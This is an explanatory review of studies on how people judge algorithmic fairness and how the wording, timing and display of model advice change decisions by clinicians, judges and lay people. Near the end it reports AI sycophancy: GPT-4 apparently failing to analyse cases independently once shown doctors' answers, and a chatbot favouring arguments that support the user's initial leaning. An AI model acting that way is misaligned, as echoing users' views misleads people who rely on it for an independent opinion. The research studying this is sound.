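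Dodge and colleagues found a conflict between reassuring people and helping them notice problems. Explanations that listed every input and its influence, and those that described results for people in the same demographic group, made people more confident that they understood the model and made it seem fairer. But case-based and sensitivity-based explanations were better at exposing unfair differences between individual cases. A company that tested explanations only by asking whether customers found the model fair could choose a style that hides the model's faults.

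An explanation can also change people's minds by giving a reason for something that looks wrong. Nyarko and colleagues found that people generally opposed using race and gender to assess defendants' risk. Support rose substantially when the researchers told them that including these characteristics could improve outcomes for minority groups. A good explanation should arguably do this, provided the claim is true of the model in question.

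### What readers add to an explanation

Readers may also draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

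One explanation, for example, was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model. The bars gave the size of each measurement's influence but not its direction, so the chart could show that glucose mattered most but not whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The correct answer to a statement about direction was therefore "cannot infer".

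| Explanation | Correct answers when the explanation settled the question |
|---|---|
| Chart of how predictions change with two measurements | 85% |
| Bar chart of each measurement's importance | 68% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or decision tree | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. They did best with the explanation that described the smallest change, answering 39% correctly, and significantly worse with the other three. Random guessing among three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. The two charts were the easiest to understand, but their readers were more likely to infer something the charts did not show. For two of the four explanations, people who wrongly thought they could judge the open statement were more confident than those who recognised that they could not.

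Some of these mistakes may come from general knowledge. Many people know that a high body mass index is associated with diabetes, and participants may have assumed that the model would reflect this. The assumption is often right, but a model can behave differently from the disease it is supposed to predict. Participants may also have expected every question to have a definite answer, as most survey questions do.

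The same tendency could affect judgements of fairness, although Xuan and colleagues did not test this. A patient who learns that a hospital's score uses diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race might conclude that it treats equally ill Black and white patients alike. This would have been wrong for the hospital algorithm that predicted costs. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limitations or adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out.

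### Judging an algorithm by its verdict

People also judge an algorithm by what it decides about them. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) studied 579 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker saw a description of the algorithm and a table of its error rates for different groups, then entered a worker ID and learned whether they had passed. The researchers assigned these results at random and explained this afterwards.

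Half the workers saw similar error rates, between 6.2% and 6.5%, for every group. The others saw large differences, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, or 0.7% for white people and 6.4% for Asian people. Workers then answered six questions about fairness on a seven-point scale.

The study's regression implies that, among workers who had expected to pass, failing lowered the average rating by 1.03 points and seeing unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40 points.

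| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar error rates | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| Unequal error rates | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Workers who passed therefore tended to give an algorithm with very unequal errors a higher fairness rating than workers who failed gave one with equal errors. This could be reasonable, because someone who knows their work is good learns from an unexpected failure that the algorithm makes mistakes. But failing also lowered the ratings of workers who had expected to fail, so surprise cannot be the whole explanation.

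The comparison between 1.03 and 0.40 depends on how the researchers represented bias. They tried only one set of unequal error rates, and larger differences might have mattered more. The table also did not show whether the errors helped or harmed the people concerned. A group's 10% error rate could come from the algorithm rejecting good workers or passing poor ones. Two of the six questions asked whether the process would make mistakes and whether it would lead to great hiring decisions, so the ratings measured confidence in the algorithm as well as fairness.

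Descriptions of how the organisation had built the algorithm had little effect on ratings. It made no significant overall difference whether experts had written the rules or a computer had learned them from data, whether staff reviewed the decisions, or whether the organisation published details of the system. But unequal error rates lowered ratings by about half a point more when the organisation published these details. Wang and colleagues suggest that openness may lead people to expect a fairer system. If so, people could penalise an organisation that publishes its methods more heavily for the same bias than one that keeps them secret.

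Passing or failing strongly affected the ratings given by workers without a degree, but workers with more than a bachelor's degree gave similar ratings either way. This result is less certain than the main one because the most educated group had only 70 workers.

### Knowing that groups differ

Facts about the groups can also change what seems fair. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a study of infra-marginality, the problem that a single standard can produce unequal results when groups differ.

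The 85 participants answered 28 questions about a system for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and Race A had three times as much training data. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems from 1 to 7.

| System | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
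|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Original difference kept | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate for both races, participants thought the equal systems were fairer. When participants had no information about the separate models, they preferred the system that was equal at the higher level. But when the separate models differed in accuracy by ten points, as they did in more than half the questions, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating.

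Tong and colleagues conclude that people often find unequal performance fair when it seems to reflect a real difference between the groups. Their results on training data offer some support. Participants more clearly favoured keeping the difference when the race with more data had the less accurate model, presumably because they reasoned that a shortage of data could not explain the lower accuracy, so cancer must be harder to detect in that group. When the race with more data also had the more accurate model, their ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly.

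The preference for keeping the difference over a system that is 88% accurate for everyone is still odd. Keeping the difference leads to more misdiagnoses for Race B without benefiting Race A, so it is hard to see how it could be fairer. Participants may have doubted that 88% was achievable for both races, or may have favoured the option whose numbers matched those in the question. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the original figures as a reference point, much as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did with lives saved or lost. The evidence for this preference is also weaker than the evidence that participants preferred keeping the difference to giving both races the average accuracy. That second preference is easier to defend, because equalising at the average would lower accuracy for Race A by five points.

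The participants were also unusual, since Tong and colleagues recruited mainly students and data scientists. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish it, and the researchers excluded others for rushing, giving nearly identical ratings throughout or answering repeated questions inconsistently. These checks are sensible, but they may also have removed people who had no settled view of what was fair. The results therefore describe technically trained people with fairly stable opinions, and patients might judge fairness differently.

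### What a fairness rating is worth

Most of these experiments randomly assigned people to formats, labels or results, so they can show that presentation changed participants' judgements. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for a defendant or a hospital patient. Gaba and colleagues, for example, paid participants the same whatever they chose. Wang and colleagues came closer to a real decision by leading workers to believe the result was their own. Of the 39 studies in Starke and colleagues' review, 23 took place in the United States, and none used a validated scale for the different aspects of perceived fairness in algorithms.

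A low rating can still be useful evidence. Fairness depends partly on values, and the people an algorithm affects have as much right to an opinion on those as its designers. They may also know about harms missing from the data. Starke and colleagues cite studies in which people who thought an algorithm unfair were more inclined to protest, withdraw a job application or sue, so an institution has practical reasons to pay attention even if it thinks they are wrong.

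However, an algorithm can also get a low average rating simply because it rejects many people. If Wang and colleagues' estimate held elsewhere, a scheme that rejected 80% of applicants would score about 0.6 points lower than an equally fair one that rejected 20%. That is more than the 0.4 points by which unequal error rates lowered the algorithm's rating in their study. An organisation comparing two systems by their ratings would at least have to compare the ratings of accepted and rejected applicants separately.

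A high rating may be even less informative. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, explained one of four fairness rules for hiring to each of 349 Americans, then tested their understanding. On average, participants got about half the questions right, and their confidence in applying the rule was unrelated to their scores. People who understood a rule better tended to like it slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.11, so understanding accounts for about 1% of the differences in how much people liked the rules. This is still a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as approval, especially since people with less education understood the rules less well.

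People also cannot always detect unfairness that affects them. Patients could not have discovered the hospital algorithm's bias from their own scores, so surveying them could not have replaced examining the medical records.

The reasons people give may therefore be more useful than their ratings. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study, who had seen the unequal error rates, wrote that being a woman over 54 put her at two disadvantages. Her rating alone could have meant only that she expected to fail, but the organisation could check the reason she gave. The table she had seen did show higher error rates for women and for people over 45.

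## How the presentation of model advice changes decisions

What people think of an adviser can be a poor guide to what they do with its advice, so research on whether presentation changes decisions has to measure the decisions themselves. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

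### Instructions and flags

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, ran an experiment with 438 clinicians from American and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions said to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Either mistake can be dangerous, since a violent patient may hurt first responders, and police may endanger a man who was never violent.

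The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants got no advice. Four others got advice from either an unbiased or a deliberately biased version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Fine-tuning on only 2,000 short sentences made the model suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants received the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others received it as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Under the rules of the task, both messages called for the same action.

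The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. The odds are the chance that someone calls the police divided by the chance that they don't, and a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same for both groups of men.

| | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
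| Others: African-American compared with white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others: Muslim men compared with men of unstated religion | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios in the middle column differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinical experience did little to prevent this disparity.

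Adam and colleagues also measured how closely people followed the advice. An instruction from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.8 among clinicians and 3.8 among the other participants, while the biased model's flags had no detectable effect on either group. This contrast is stronger evidence for the effect of wording than the racial gaps are. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 for African-American men could easily be due to chance.

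People were also less likely to follow unbiased advice when it came as a flag. An unbiased instruction multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7, and an unbiased flag by only 1.6. The other participants followed unbiased instructions, but unbiased flags had no significant effect on them. The researchers suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because the biased model raised so many. The main results don't measure whether calling the police was the right decision, so they can't show how much people lost by ignoring sound advice. A hospital with an accurate model could lose much of its benefit by replacing instructions with flags.

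The summaries stated race explicitly, which may have put participants on their guard. Adam and colleagues accept that conveying race through a name or a voice might have revealed prejudice even without advice. Flags may also do harm outside the laboratory. The review *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems in policing* cites a study by Kane and colleagues in which people with a mental health flag in police systems were more likely to be charged and spent longer in custody than people without one. Flagged people may have differed in other ways, so the flag did not necessarily cause these outcomes.

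### When a score changes the aim

A score can change decisions even when no instruction comes with it. Suppose a loan officer weighs defaults against wrongful refusals, as the employer weighed bad hires against missed sellers. If a default seems one and a half times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, the officer should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 40%. If seeing default scores all day makes a default seem three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold falls to 25%. The officer then no longer lends to an applicant with a 30% risk, although their estimate of that risk has not changed. Avoiding defaults was one consideration among several and has become more of an objective in itself. The officer's screen also has no number for the good that a loan would do, even though governments offer some loans specifically to help people whom banks consider too risky.

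In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) looked for this effect in an online experiment with 2,140 Americans. About half dealt with defendants awaiting trial and half with applications for government home improvement loans. Some saw a risk score in steps of ten percentage points, with no recommendation. A quarter of participants estimated each person's risk, and the rest decided whether to detain the defendant or refuse the loan. No participant did both, because asking for an estimate would have drawn attention to risk.

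The researchers took the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the deciders perceived, and fitted

log odds of detention or refusal = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown,

where "shown" is 1 for people who saw the score and 0 for the others. If scores only improved people's estimates, c and d would both be zero. A positive c means that people become harsher even at low risk, and a positive d means that they respond more strongly as risk rises.

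In the loan setting, c was positive. The score lowered the average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made estimates more accurate, but the refusal rate barely changed (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it). At a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of refusal was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. In a simulation, the refusal rate dropped to 14.9% when the score affected only people's estimates, but was 23.2% when it also changed how they weighed risk.

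For defendants, d was positive. The score reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points at 60%. Black defendants had higher perceived risks on average, so they gained less from the leniency at low perceived risk. The simulated gap between Black and white detention rates was 5.6 points if the score changed only the estimates of risk, and 7.5 points if it also changed how people weighed that risk.

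Whether this harmed Black defendants depends on whether they are compared with white defendants or with how they would otherwise have been treated. The change in weighing reduced detention by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants, and the false positive rate also fell. A court might welcome this result if it wanted fewer people in jail, but not if it wanted to narrow the racial gap. Green and Chen object that such a shift in policy would happen without anyone choosing it or even noticing it. Their participants didn't notice it, and those who had seen the scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

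Incentives may also explain the loan result. People who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to study the score, but the deciders did not. If the deciders had ignored the score, refusals would have stayed about the same, which is close to what happened. This explanation fits the results for defendants less well, because the score clearly changed whom people detained.

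All the participants were lay people. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises an experiment in which risk information led real judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones. Green and Chen point out that this experiment recorded only decisions, so the judges may have changed their estimates of risk, the weight they gave to it, or both.

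### How officials use scores

Judges and caseworkers use scores for years, and some keep pursuing aims that the scores leave out. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the use of risk scores in American sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations, and neither public safety nor incarceration detectably improved. According to the abstract of the paper's 2019 version, high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but judges were consistently lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Many people think the young are less to blame for their crimes, so judges may have been lenient deliberately rather than because they misunderstood the scores.

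Other officials pay little attention to scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool's recommendations. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but noticed extreme ones. Averaging the scores' effect across all cases would hide this pattern.

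People are sometimes right to ignore a score. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-maltreatment hotline whose scoring tool had shown some wrong scores because of a technical glitch. After the hotline adopted the tool, decisions moved closer to its assessments, but staff were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong. They evidently had other information that helped them recognise some of the errors. By contrast, the doctors who used the hospital cost algorithm corrected very little of its bias.

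Judges' discretion can also make decisions worse. Green and Chen cite evaluations in which judges disproportionately overrode recommendations to release defendants, and others in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than similar white ones. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically, so a judge who cites a score may not have relied on it.

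These findings contradict the laboratory results less than they seem to. Leniency toward young defendants shows that judges kept one competing aim. But the sentencing records do not include the judges' own estimates of risk, so they cannot show whether the scores made judges care more about risk in other cases.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common proposal is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the model's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that this kind of prompt reduces uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do, at least in single decisions. Explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. But when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three versions of the prompt failed to reduce the influence of biased advice, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful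 thinking.

People who decide before seeing a model's advice may also benefit less from it when it is good. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 designed for diagnosis. One group could consult the model from the start. The other first answered using the usual resources, such as medical reference sites, then saw the model's analysis and revised their answers.

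| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the model's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points, than those who answered first. Among doctors who answered first, scores on these items rose in 52 cases after they saw the advice and fell in only 12.

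In a 2026 trial with GPT-5, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, rejecting good advice was also a larger problem than following bad advice. Clinicians working alone listed the correct diagnosis among their top three suggestions in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% when they had the model's advice and 77.1% for the model alone. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer because of the advice. A prompt that made them more sceptical could prevent a few of these errors but cause them to miss many correct diagnoses, though this trade-off would be different with a less accurate model.

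With chatbots, a person who decides first can also influence the advice. Doctors in Everett's second group pasted their answers into GPT-4 along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured a similar tendency in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. A second opinion that mostly repeats the first makes people more confident but gives them little new information. Designers could avoid some of this by having the model answer before it receives the user's view.

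Seeing the model's answer first is a disadvantage when people need varied ideas. In *Timing Matters* (2025), participants who used a language model from the start of an idea-writing task produced ideas closer to the model's than those who first worked alone. They also wrote fewer ideas on average (3.9 against 5.6), though the difference in number was not quite statistically significant. Similarity to the model's ideas may be a problem for a writer, but it usually isn't for a doctor, who wants the correct diagnosis even if the model has already suggested it.

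### Displaying confidence

Designers could instead show how sure the model is, so that people follow strong advice and check weak advice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three such displays with answers from a language model. One marked uncertainty on individual words or parts of words, another on the relations stated between things, and a third on the answer as a whole.

Marking individual words made people agree with the model more often without making them better at finding its errors. Perhaps the many unmarked words looked as if somebody had checked them. Marking relations and marking the whole answer both made people less confident in their final answers. But marking relations also led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the model. A warning meant to encourage checking can therefore lead people to check less, because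 they treat it as a check the system has already done.

Adding analysis does not reliably help either. Li (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, showed people a language model's comments on how each feature of a case might have contributed to an AI recommendation. The comments did not significantly improve decisions, whether people saw them one at a time or all together. People's reliance on the advice did improve when a system selected comments by predicting how each would affect their decision. A company could use the same technique to steer people towards the decision it prefers.

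### Separating the score, the wording and the rules

A court that introduces a risk tool usually changes several things together. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, gives judges three risk scores and a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. A fixed formula produces the recommendation by combining the scores with other information, including how much risk the local authorities will tolerate (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). In a randomised trial of the tool, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found little overall effect on a judge's decisions. Random assignment makes this good evidence about the combined effect of the scores and the recommendation, but it cannot show whether they had separate effects that offset each other. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial in Utah, in which the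 researchers also recorded all the information available to judges. This makes it easier to compare similar cases, but the trial still randomised the advice as a whole.

Kentucky is a rare case in which the recommendation changed while the risk score stayed the same. Court staff told judges by phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law introduced a recommendation to release all low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The rate of release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants.

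Part of this could still be an effect of the score, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore looked at defendants just either side of the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to be released without money bail. Before it, the gap was already 6.5 points because of the risk label and differences in past convictions. The increase in the gap is

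6.2 points = effect of the recommendation + (1 − s) × effect of the label,

where s is the share of cases in which judges already used the risk level. To estimate s, she used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not, and arrived at about 80%. Even if the label explained the entire gap before the law, its full effect would be 6.5 / 0.8, or about 8.1 points, and a fifth of that is 1.6. At least 4.6 points would then be due to the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants just above the line avoided money bail, so this is an increase of nearly 30%, and Albright puts the range at 30 to 40%.

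She suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, since a judge who releases someone who is then rearrested can point to the law. This would explain why the recommendation also affected decisions about people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though it gave judges no new information about them. But judges may also have deferred to the legislature, or preferred not to give the reason the law required for an override. That reason could be as short as "flight risk", and judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

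The recommendation also reflected a policy choice that was not part of the score. Legislators applied it to everyone with fewer than 14 points out of 24, whereas a cutoff of 4 would have roughly matched judges' existing decisions. Legislators could have used the same scores to recommend harsher decisions.

Adam and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of presentation better, because participants faced no rule about overrides and no blame for mistakes. However, when the model favoured medical help, the instruction group read a recommendation and the flag group saw no flag, so part of the effect may come from the missing message rather than the wording.

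A second look can improve an answer even without advice, and Everett's doctors who answered first had both more time with each case and the model's analysis. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) uses a design that can separate the effect of advice from that of a second look. One group revises its answers with no new information, another sees a language model's answer, and a third also sees the model's stated confidence. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) similarly compares rules for accepting advice. Some students must accept or reject each of an AI's writing suggestions, while others must also write a reason for every choice.

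Courts could adapt this by giving every judge the same score and separately randomizing whether the message recommends an action and whether an override needs a reason. In Kentucky, the recommendation and the duty to give a reason took effect on the same day.
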